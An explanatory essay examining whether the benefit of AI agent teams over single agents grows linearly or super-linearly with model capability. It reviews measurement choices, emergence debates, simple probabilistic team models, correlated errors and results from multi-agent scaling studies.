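# Does the benefit of coordination between AI agents grow linearly or super-linearly with model capability?

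## What the question asks: team benefit, model capability and the shape of a curve

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reasons about what to do next, uses a tool such as a web search, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes the task or runs out of budget. An agent team, which research papers usually call a "multi-agent system", is two or more agents that work on one task and pass information or results between them. Teams sometimes do better than one agent and sometimes worse. The question is how that difference changes as the underlying model gets stronger. If the advantage of teams grows faster and faster, forecasts based on single agents will understate what later models can do in groups. If it shrinks, teams are mostly a stopgap until better models arrive.

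Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an example in a 2025 account of its own research system. The task was to name every board member of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while several agents working as a team split the job and found the correct answers.

There is more than one way to organize such a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the Google and MIT study behind the claim that coordination benefits grow linearly with capability, distinguish four. Applied to the board members, they would look roughly like this:

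- Independent: the agents search without ever talking to each other, and a final step pastes their findings together without checking them.
- Centralized: a lead agent hands out the companies, reads what comes back, and sends agents out again where something is missing.
- Decentralized: there is no lead. The agents show each other their lists and argue over several rounds until they agree.
- Hybrid: a lead agent hands out the work, and the agents can also message one another directly.

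### The benefit and the budget

The coordination benefit is the team's score on a task minus the single-agent baseline, which is the score one agent built on the same model gets alone.

Five agents usually use more computation than one, and more computation often helps even without teamwork. Anthropic writes that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and they are the usual measure of its computation. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. So the lone agent in the board-member example may have needed more tokens rather than other agents.

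A compute-matched comparison is meant to settle that by giving the team and the single agent the same total compute. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) made this comparison on questions that require chaining several facts together, using three model families and five team designs. With equal budgets of "thinking" tokens, the single agent matched or beat the teams, except where something had badly degraded its use of the text it was given. Researchers still have to judge what to hold equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum total number of reasoning rounds, so each team member got fewer rounds than the single agent. But rounds vary in length, so the team and the single agent may still use different numbers of tokens.

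Matching also matters for the shape of the curve. If stronger models are better at turning extra tokens into correct answers, the team's lead in an unmatched comparison would grow with capability even if the messages between agents were worthless. Unmatched comparisons are still useful to someone with a deadline, who may be willing to pay for ten agents at once, but they measure the combined effect of extra spending and coordination.

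### Reading the curve

On a graph of coordination benefit against model capability, linear growth is a straight upward line, with each equal step in capability adding the same benefit. If growth is super-linear, each step adds more than the one before. The curve could instead show little or no benefit up to some level of capability and then rise suddenly. It could also flatten or fall, for instance because the single agent has become so good that a team has little left to fix. Telling a straight line from an accelerating curve takes at least three models, because a straight line fits any two points, and it takes many more if the scores are noisy.

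The benefit of coordination is how much a team outscores a single model, not the team's score itself. Suppose three successively stronger models score 20, 30 and 40% alone, and 30, 40 and 50% as teams. Both sets of scores rise linearly, but the benefit stays at 10 points. Evidence that scores rise linearly with capability therefore doesn't show whether the benefit rises at all.

### The shape depends on the measure

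This table shows three models with less convenient numbers. All the figures are invented, and the last three rows are calculated from the first two.

| | Weakest model | Middle model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Score as a team | 30% | 55% | 90% |
| Gain in points | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Gain in per cent of the baseline | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Share of failures removed | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

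Measured in points, the benefit rises and then falls. As a percentage of the model's solo score, it falls throughout. As a share of failures removed, it doubles with each model. Per hundred tasks, the team solves 10 of the 80 that the weakest model fails alone, 15 of the middle model's 60, and 10 of the strongest model's 20. Depending on the measure, the same six scores can show that the benefit of teamwork shrinks as models improve, peaks with the middle model, or grows at an increasing rate.

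Each measure has its own bias. Gains in points are capped, because a model that scores 80% alone can gain at most 20 points. Gains in per cent make improvements to weak models look large, since going from 1% to 3% counts as a 200% improvement. The share of failures removed is more sensitive to luck when scores are high. On a hundred-task test, one lucky extra success removes 1.25% of the weakest model's failures and 5% of the strongest model's. Points suit somebody who earns money per finished task, and the share of failures removed suits somebody who worries about reliability. Kim and colleagues give most of their results in per cent, but they also define an error ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. One minus that ratio is the share of failures removed, so readers can convert between that share and the per cent gain where they report the underlying scores.

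### The shape also depends on the capability scale

The bottom axis has the same problem. A capability index combines many benchmark scores into one number for a model's general ability. Kim and colleagues used the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Another widely used index is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI.

Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on some index, and their teams gain 5, 10 and 15 points. The benefit grows linearly, by half a point per index point. If a second index ranks the models in the same order but scores them 50, 60 and 65, the benefit still grows by half a point per index point between the first two models, but by a full point between the last two. The benefit now accelerates, even though the models and teams are the same.

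Some features of an index are arbitrary but harmless. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch's index, point out that their model fits the data equally well if one shifts all the capabilities and difficulties by a constant, or stretches the whole scale by a constant factor. (Epoch currently pins the scale down by setting the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.) Neither operation can bend a straight line. What can bend it is uneven stretching, and there the index rests on an assumption. Epoch supposes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-curve,

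score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. The spacing between models comes out of that formula. Ho and colleagues chose it for simplicity, and they readily admit that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built a separate capability scale from Artificial Analysis's benchmark results. Its ranking of models agreed closely with the firm's own index, with a rank correlation between 0.91 and 0.99 depending on the index version. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so the gaps between them could still differ by any amount across the two scales.

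The spacing can also change within one index. The nine models that Kim and colleagues tested had values from 42 to 71. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that version 4.0 used a new mix of tests and that its top model, GPT-5.2, scored 51. GPT-5.2 is newer than any of those nine models. For version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of the tests, dropped another and reweighted the rest. Scores from different versions therefore shouldn't be plotted on the same axis.

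Ho and colleagues also compared their capability score with each model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete at a given success rate. The score tracked the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, and by their fitted formula the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability. A coordination benefit that is linear in the capability score would therefore grow by the same amount each time the horizon doubles, from one hour to two and then from two hours to four. Plotted against hours, the same benefit would grow more and more slowly. Since both scales are reasonable but give curves of different shapes, a claim of acceleration is more credible if it holds on several scales.

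### Jumps, and the debate over emergent abilities

A jump in the coordination benefit would be an example of emergence, which researchers have debated for years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and similar arithmetic, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, and then accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The same happened with Google's LaMDA models at 68 billion parameters.

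Wei and colleagues also called a technique emergent if it does nothing, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only from around 100 billion parameters. Another technique they list is self-consistency, where the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. It began to help in LaMDA at 68 billion parameters. Self-consistency is close to having a team of agents work independently and then vote, and it is probably the nearest precedent for a coordination benefit that appears suddenly.

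*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) is the best-known rebuttal. It argues that the choice of metric can make steady improvement look something like a jump. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and three successively larger models get each digit right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. But if only a fully correct answer counts, and the errors are independent, the score is the per-digit probability to the fifth power, which rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

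Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models by counting wrong tokens, and the jumps smoothed out. With larger test sets, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a simpler version of the mechanism, in which applying a pass mark to a smoothly rising hidden score can make the reported result go from 0 to 1 in one step. Agent benchmarks often use pass marks, such as whether a software fix passes its tests.

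The rebuttal did not settle the question. Wei and colleagues had already raised the metric problem and noted that a few tasks jumped even with partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and found a tipping point on multiple-choice exams when the training loss, the model's average error at predicting text, fell below a certain level. The tipping point persisted under two continuous metrics. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) also object to the replacement metric. Under that metric, a model that answers 2724 when the right sum is 9724 has only one wrong digit, although it is off by 7000. But the survey also describes Sun and Wang's re-analysis of several thousand public models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

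In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that draws on both camps. They trained the same small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data. Near the critical size, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the skill and one that had not, and the clusters remained visible under continuous metrics. So the jump is real for any single model, but the chance of landing in the successful cluster changes gradually with size. Studies of teams typically test one released model at each level of capability, so if only the strongest of three models benefits from teamwork, the result might reflect a threshold or the luck of one training run.

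Jumps may also be more predictable than they looked. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made benchmarks gradually easier, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution, so that even weak models scored above zero and there was a trend to extrapolate. On grade-school maths problems, they used small models, with at most a thousandth of the target model's training computation, to forecast an accuracy of 25.9%, and came within 3 percentage points. An ordinary extrapolation from the same small models missed by 13 points. Across several model families and benchmarks, the method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. If something similar works for agent teams, today's models could help predict a later rise even if they show a flat line now.

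### Better agents or more agents

"Scaling" agent teams can mean two things, which *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) calls capability scaling, where the agents become more capable, and structure scaling, where there are more agents or their roles are more varied. We can treat the benefit as a function B(c, n) of capability c and number of agents n. Testing whether coordination helps stronger models more means varying c while holding n fixed, but much of the literature varies n.

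*More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), for instance, had many copies of a model answer a question and vote. Fifteen copies of Llama2-13B did about as well as one copy of the much larger Llama2-70B. Extra copies can therefore make up for lower capability, at least on those tasks, but this result leaves open whether more capable models gain more from being copied. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) reported "collaborative emergence" and a "collaborative scaling law", in which performance follows an S-shaped curve as agents are added. Both terms describe the effect of team size, not model capability.

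Later results on increasing n, the number of agents, are mostly less favorable. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found diminishing returns to extra agents, which set in later if the agents differ from each other. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance tends to rise up to a best team size and then decline. On logic problems it can decline from the start, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B dropped by 27.45% between one agent and eight. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small pilot how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. In some teams that number has a fixed upper limit, however many agents are added.

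Team size and model capability can interact, which adds to the confusion. If the best team size differs between weak and strong models, a study that gives every model a team of four may find a different curve from one that gives each model its best team size.

The term "super-linear" has also been used for growth with the number of agents, rather than with model capability. *Avalon-M1* (2026) fitted power laws to organizations of agents and found that public messages grew super-linearly with the number of agents, while the amount of code they produced grew sub-linearly. The same paper describes the largest team on record, the roughly ten thousand simultaneous agents that produced OpenAI's 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous, previously open question about the equations of fluid flow. Nobody ran a single agent on the problem for comparison, so the size of the coordination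 benefit is unknown.

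## Why the curve could bend either way: simple models of a team

Simple arithmetic can produce most of the possible curves. The four small models of a team below predict different changes in the benefit of coordination as the agents improve. In the first two, capability is p, the chance that one agent succeeds alone. The models also assume that agents succeed or fail independently of each other, which is badly wrong for language models, so they are better guides to the curve's possible shapes than to actual numbers.

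### Four tries and a perfect checker

Suppose four agents attempt a problem separately, and a perfect checker (for a mathematical proof, this could be proof-checking software) picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. The team fails only if all four agents fail, so it succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^4.

Subtracting p gives the gain over one try. An agent that solves a problem 10% of the time gains 24 points. The gain peaks at about 47 points when p is about 0.37, then falls to 10 points at p = 0.9. Weak agents rarely produce a correct answer for the checker to find, and strong agents usually succeed on the first try.

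With more tries, the benefit in percentage points peaks for weaker models, at p = 0.23 with ten tries and p = 0.05 with a hundred. The benefit of a very large team would therefore start shrinking while the model is still quite bad at the task. The share of failures removed, however, always rises with p. With four tries it is 1 − (1 − p)^3, which goes from 27% at p = 0.1 to 99% at p = 0.8.

The formula holds for a single problem but can mislead when applied to an average score. Suppose an agent has a 74% chance on half the problems in a test and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 37%, but four tries add only 13 points instead of 47. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this when they studied Pythia, a family of open language models, on 128 mathematics problems. Each problem followed the formula,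 but the average improved much more slowly with extra tries because a few problems had a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

### A vote of three

Most tasks have no perfect checker, and a vote is a poor substitute. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one model answered correctly. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

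If three agents vote and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. The gain over a single agent is therefore 3p² − 2p³ − p. The table compares this with the gain from four tries and a perfect checker.

| Score of one agent | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from four tries and a perfect checker, in points | 39 | 47 | 37 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
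| Gain from a vote of three, in points | −10 | −5 | +5 | +10 | +7 | +1 |

Voting does harm below p = 0.5, because when each agent is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. Above 0.5 it helps, and the gain peaks at just under 10 points near p = 0.79. An experimenter who tested models scoring 20, 35 and 50% would find gains of −9.6, −6.8 and 0 points, and might well conclude that the benefit accelerates. With models scoring 50, 65 and 80%, the gains would be 0, 6.8 and 9.6 points, and the benefit would seem to be levelling off.

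The threshold at 50% applies when all the wrong votes go to the same answer. When agents can answer with any number, wrong answers tend to scatter, and the right answer can win with far fewer than half the votes. But some threshold remains, since the right answer still has to be more common than any particular wrong one. This may partly explain why self-consistency helped only the larger LaMDA models.

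### A chain of ten hand-offs

Agents in a team also pass work to each other. If a job needs ten hand-offs to succeed, and each succeeds with probability q, they all succeed with probability q^10. That is 0.11 at q = 0.8, 0.35 at q = 0.9 and 0.90 at q = 0.99. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24 percentage points, and the slightly smaller rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 56. I think this is the best argument for super-linear growth among the four models.

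However, q^10 is the team's score, and the benefit of coordination is that score minus what a lone agent would get. If the job is too big for any single agent, a lone agent scores zero and the benefit accelerates as q rises. If a lone agent would go through the same ten steps with the same reliability, it also scores q^10, so the benefit is zero however good the model gets.

The acceleration also depends on measuring progress in q. On an S-curve like the one behind Epoch's index, each equal step in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If that factor were about ten, q would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and the chain's success rate would rise from 0.1% to 35%, 90% and 99%. The curve would therefore accelerate at first and then flatten.

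The curve is less steep if agents can spot a failed hand-off and repeat it once. At q = 0.8, a single retry raises the reliability of each hand-off to 0.96 and the chain's success rate from 11% to 66%, so a better model can improve that rate by much less.

### Splitting the work

Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper by the computer architect Gene Amdahl, is about speed. If n agents can share a fraction f of a job, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the team finishes faster than one agent by a factor of

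1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

Ten agents work 5.3 times as fast as one if they can split 90% of the work, and 1.8 times as fast if they can split half. Adding more agents could never raise these speed-ups above 10 and 2.

Capability does not appear in the formula. If a new model does every part of the job twice as fast, both alone and in a team, the speed-up from using a team does not change. The curve bends upward only if better models can split work that weaker ones have to do in order. With ten agents, if f, the share of the work that can be split, rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the speed-up rises from 1.8 to 2.7 to 5.3.

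People may also give stronger models bigger jobs. Suppose ten agents spend 10% of their time on work that has to happen in order and 90% on work they divide among themselves. One agent would need 9.1 times as long to do the same job. This calculation follows Gustafson's law, which is more favorable to teams because it assumes the divisible part of the job grows with the team.

### Agents built on one model make the same mistakes

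Asking four copies of a model is more like asking one person four times than asking four people. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which deals with competition mathematics, gives the standard correction: N attempts are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if all the attempts fail on the same problems). At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6. At ρ = 0.1, according to *Odds Law* (2026), a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters.

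We can model shared errors in the vote of three by assuming that all three agents give the same answer with probability ρ and otherwise answer independently. The gain is then 1 − ρ times what it was, so at ρ = 0.5 the peak drops from 9.6 points to 4.8. The gain from four tries and a perfect checker shrinks by the same factor. Shared errors help the chain of hand-offs, because failures that happen together spoil fewer jobs. If all ten hand-offs always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed with probability q rather than q^10, and the acceleration would disappear.

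Votes among copies of one model often add little. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test of legal document understanding, taking the majority answer from three identical requests changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 points. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three Gemini runs scored 77.4, while a single call scored 78.5, because the runs misread the videos in the same way. The same errors can also recur when the vote is repeated. On a workflow-planning task in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), when votes among samples from Qwen3.5-9B were wrong on the same problem in two separate runs, the same wrong plan won both times in 24 of 25 cases.

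If ρ were the same for every model, the curves for voting and for the checker would be lower but keep their shape. If stronger models make more similar mistakes, the benefit peaks earlier and falls faster. The best evidence on this is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Google and MIT one), which compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some of that may be because the questions that strong models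 still miss are the most misleading ones or have errors in the answer key, but shared mistakes make voting less useful whatever their cause.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* points in the same direction for copies of one model. On three benchmarks, the limit on what a debating team of any size could produce was the equivalent of between 1.2 and 1.8 independent answers for Qwen2.5-7B, and between 1.0 and 1.3 for the larger Qwen2.5-32B. This evidence is weaker because the measure also counts agreement on right answers, and copies of a more accurate model will agree more often. Mixing three model families raised the limit to between 1.8 and 2.9.

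Using different models doesn't always make their errors independent enough for voting to help. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls on large US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent voters. This is an extreme case, because almost every call from all three was "buy".

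Even the corrected formula can overestimate how well large teams perform. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) ran 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The measured figure rests on 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3 to 8%. Whatever the rate, voting can't recover an answer that none of the models gave. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) applies a similar limit to compute-matched comparisons. With a big enough budget, many parallel samples beat one agent that thinks for longer if the samples all fail together less often than the single agent still fails after thinking for as long as is useful. By this account, a stronger model increases the advantage of teams only if it reduces shared failures faster than it reduces the failures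 that long thinking can't fix.

When a single agent already scores highly, the overhead of coordinating can make a team do worse than that agent alone. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the Google and MIT study, reports this pattern, called capability saturation. The formulas also leave out agents learning from each other as they work, which could increase the benefit of a team. In *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35% of 23 hard mathematics problems with independent agents and 57% with a team of four.

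### Testing the predictions of distributed computing

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues; preprint March 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* November 18, 2026) tested whether the theory of how many computers work together on one job also applies to AI agents. The theory predicts that Amdahl's law limits a team's speed-up. It also predicts that teams without central control will waste more effort on messages and conflicts, while teams with fixed assignments will lose more time waiting for their slowest member.

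The experiments used three coding projects: a library of mathematical functions, a sales-data analysis and a program for drawing vector graphics. Each project consisted of 20 small functions. In the "highly parallel" version, 18 of these did not depend on each other. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain, each needing the one before, and in the "highly serial" version, 16 formed such a chain. Mieczkowski and colleagues treated these versions as f = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Teams had one to five agents, all built on the same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6). Every combination ran five times.

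In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions before the agents started. As predicted, the highly parallel projects sped up most and the serial ones hardly at all. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speed-up on the highly parallel projects ranges from 1.8 times for two agents to 3.6 times for five. The measured speed-up was 2.19 times, significantly below the bound, which most teams didn't reach. These conditions were close to a best case for teamwork, since no agent had to plan or negotiate the division of labor.

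In the second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks, and the median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organized team was slower than one agent. Agents overwrote each other's files or started on functions before the ones they depended on existed. In one Gemini team, all three agents claimed the same first function and didn't agree on how many decimal places it should round to. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 when tasks were assigned. Self-organized teams did spend less time waiting for slow members, as the theory predicts, but they saved only about a second per round.

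On the serial projects, teams with assigned tasks were 1.13 times as fast as one agent but used 5.83 times as many tokens. Idle agents used some of those tokens to tell their teammates that they were standing by or to congratulate them on finishing.

These experiments don't clearly show whether stronger models fit the law better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the three models whose teams did not fall significantly below Amdahl's bound in the first experiment. That is not much evidence that they reached the bound, because the model's response times varied a lot, which makes a shortfall harder to detect. The three models also come from different companies, so the difference may have little to do with capability. All three did worse in the experiment where teams had to organize themselves. There, GPT-5.2 teams needed 60 reruns because they ran out of time, while teams of Gemini 3 Flash,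 from Google's cheaper line of models, needed 5.

Self-organized teams have a lot of room to improve, so the benefit could rise steeply for a while if better models learn to divide work without getting in each other's way. On a job of fixed size, the benefit could not exceed Amdahl's bound. For five agents on the highly parallel projects, that bound is 3.6 times the speed of one agent, however capable the model.

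## The Google and MIT experiment: nine models, five ways of organizing agents

In theory, the benefit of coordination can rise, peak or fall as agents improve, so it has to be measured. Kim and colleagues tested nine language models alone and in the four kinds of team from the board-member example: independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid. The first version of their study, from December 2025, covered four benchmarks. In 2026 they added two more, bringing the total to 260 combinations of model, benchmark and organization, and then published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

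The experiment used three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their scores on the Intelligence Index ranged from 42 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 71 for GPT-5, though some of the test results behind the three lowest scores are estimates. A team normally had three agents built on the same model, plus a lead agent if it was centralized or hybrid. Every setup used the same prompts and tools. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, so it is missing from the two added benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

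The table gives the average single-agent score on each benchmark and the percentage by which the best and worst kinds of team scored above or below it.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Tasks | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 50 | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many websites | 100 | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
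| Workbench | Office chores such as email and calendars | 100 | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 20 | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralized, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 20 | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 100 | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

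The averages for the two added benchmarks include Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model from outside the main set.

Across the four original benchmarks, centralized teams averaged 46.3% and single agents 46.6%. The average benefit was about zero only because a 28-point gain on financial analysis and a 29-point loss in Minecraft cancelled out.

### Were the budgets really equal?

The study's listed settings seem to conflict with its matched limit on total reasoning rounds. A single agent gets up to 10 rounds per task. The lead of a centralized team can call on its three agents up to five times, and each agent gets three rounds per call, for a maximum of 45. The same calculation gives 27 for a decentralized team.

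Measured usage also differed between single agents and teams. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, centralized teams took 27.7, and hybrid teams took 44.3. Per token, single agents solved about three times as many tasks as centralized or decentralized teams, and five times as many as hybrid teams.

If the teams did have more computation, their losses are more striking, because they did worse despite it. Their gains are harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may have come from the extra turns.

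### Why teams did well in finance and badly in Minecraft

Kim and colleagues read through records of individual runs to find out why the results differed so much. One PlanCraft task was to make a diorite wall. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern), move the blocks onto the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centralized team split the work into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, which takes a single instant lookup, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and the third did the crafting. Only the crafting needed its own agent, and the team spent much of its effort on messages about a task with almost nothing to divide.

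In the financial example, a single agent looking into a merger searched the news, then the company filings, then one lead after another, but its search wasn't broad enough. A team can look into several of these at once. In Google's summary of the study, Kim and colleagues give the example of separate agents analyzing revenue trends, cost structures and market comparisons.

This is the same distinction that Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiments made between parallel and serial coding projects, and it probably explains most of the gap between the two benchmarks. The distinction is hard to quantify. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1 and estimated that teams start to do harm at about 0.40. But Finance Agent, where teams helped most, scores 0.407, and PlanCraft, where they did the most harm, scores 0.419. Kim and colleagues also based the scores partly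 on how much teams lost on each benchmark, so the scores can't independently explain those losses.

The PlanCraft losses also depend on the experiment's rule that a team had to work as a team. A lead agent with better judgment, and the freedom to use it, would give the whole task to one agent, so the benefit of coordination would be close to zero instead of strongly negative. Some of the measured harm might therefore go away if stronger models get better at deciding when to delegate, but the experiment didn't test that.

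Checking each other's work mattered as well. Independent teams, which had no way to catch a mistake, did worst on five of the six benchmarks. They didn't vote, so their results provide little evidence about voting. According to Google's summary, these teams "amplified errors by 17.2x", compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These multiples are estimates, based on the tokens in the records, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

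Hybrid teams, which had the most communication channels to keep track of, also had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicts over who does what. The failure rate was 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 3.2% in decentralized teams and 1.8% in centralized ones.

### Larger teams and mixed teams

Kim and colleagues kept the team size fixed in most of the experiment. In a smaller test, they varied it from one to nine agents for a weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash (index 47), and a stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro (index 65). The weaker model's teams improved as they grew to seven agents, then got worse. The stronger model's decentralized teams peaked at a smaller size, and its centralized teams gained little beyond five agents.

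If that holds generally, using teams of three for every model understates what weaker models could gain from a team of the right size. The benefit at the best team size would then fall more steeply with capability than the main results suggest. But this comparison covers only two models from one company, and the 2025 version of the paper gives a lower practical limit of three to four agents. In that version, Kim and colleagues estimated that the number of turns grows as the team size to the power 1.724, so doubling a team more than triples the turns it takes.

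The experiment also included 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than centralized teams made up only of the stronger model. With GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, the drop was similar whichever model led, at 15 points with nano as the workers and 13 with nano as the lead. Decentralized mixed teams scored 2 points higher on average than decentralized teams made up only of the stronger model. A weak agent seems to hurt a team more when the others depend on its part of the work than when they can outvote it.

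### Capability saturation

In Google's January 2026 summary, Kim and colleagues wrote that smarter models "accelerate" the need for teams, as long as the team's organization suits the task. The journal version has a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, which suggests the opposite. It refers to capability saturation, the tendency of teams to stop helping once a single agent scores highly.

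Kim and colleagues estimate that the effect of adding agents changes from positive to negative at a baseline of about 45%. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to all 260 results. They argue that above that point, fixing the few remaining failures doesn't make up for the overhead of coordinating.

The 45% figure is rough because it is the ratio of two estimated coefficients, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper also overstates the statistical support for saturation. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding because a result about the baseline stays significant (p = 0.004) after they adjust for the fact that results from the same benchmark are not independent. But that result only means that scores are higher where the single-agent baseline is higher, which is to be expected. Saturation is a claim about how the effect of *adding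 agents* depends on the baseline, and the p-value for that rises from 0.004 to 0.105 with the same adjustment.

The benchmark averages don't fully fit the 45% threshold either. On Workbench, single agents scored 62.9%, well above the threshold, yet decentralized teams still did a little better. On BrowseComp-Plus, single agents scored only 31.8%, yet centralized teams gained almost nothing. PlanCraft fits, but the single agent's high score and the team's poor one may both be due to its tasks, which take a few steps in a fixed order. With only six benchmarks, it's hard to separate the effect of a high baseline from the effect of the kind of work.

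In the journal version, Kim and colleagues describe the threshold more cautiously, as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That seems right. Someone who has measured how often one agent succeeds at a task can use the rule to guess whether a team is worth trying.

### An example: fixing software faults

Saturation is easier to see within a single benchmark, where the kind of work stays the same. The following table covers SWE-bench Verified. The team score is the average over the four kinds of team, and the benefit is in points.

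| Model | Intelligence Index | Alone | Average team | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 59 | 5% | 31.25% | +26.25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 68 | 40% | 43.75% | +3.75 |
| GPT-5 | 71 | 65% | 60% | −5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 15% | 30% | +15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 50% | 38.75% | −11.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 70% | 52.5% | −17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 70% | 45% | −25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | 75% | 66.25% | −8.75 |

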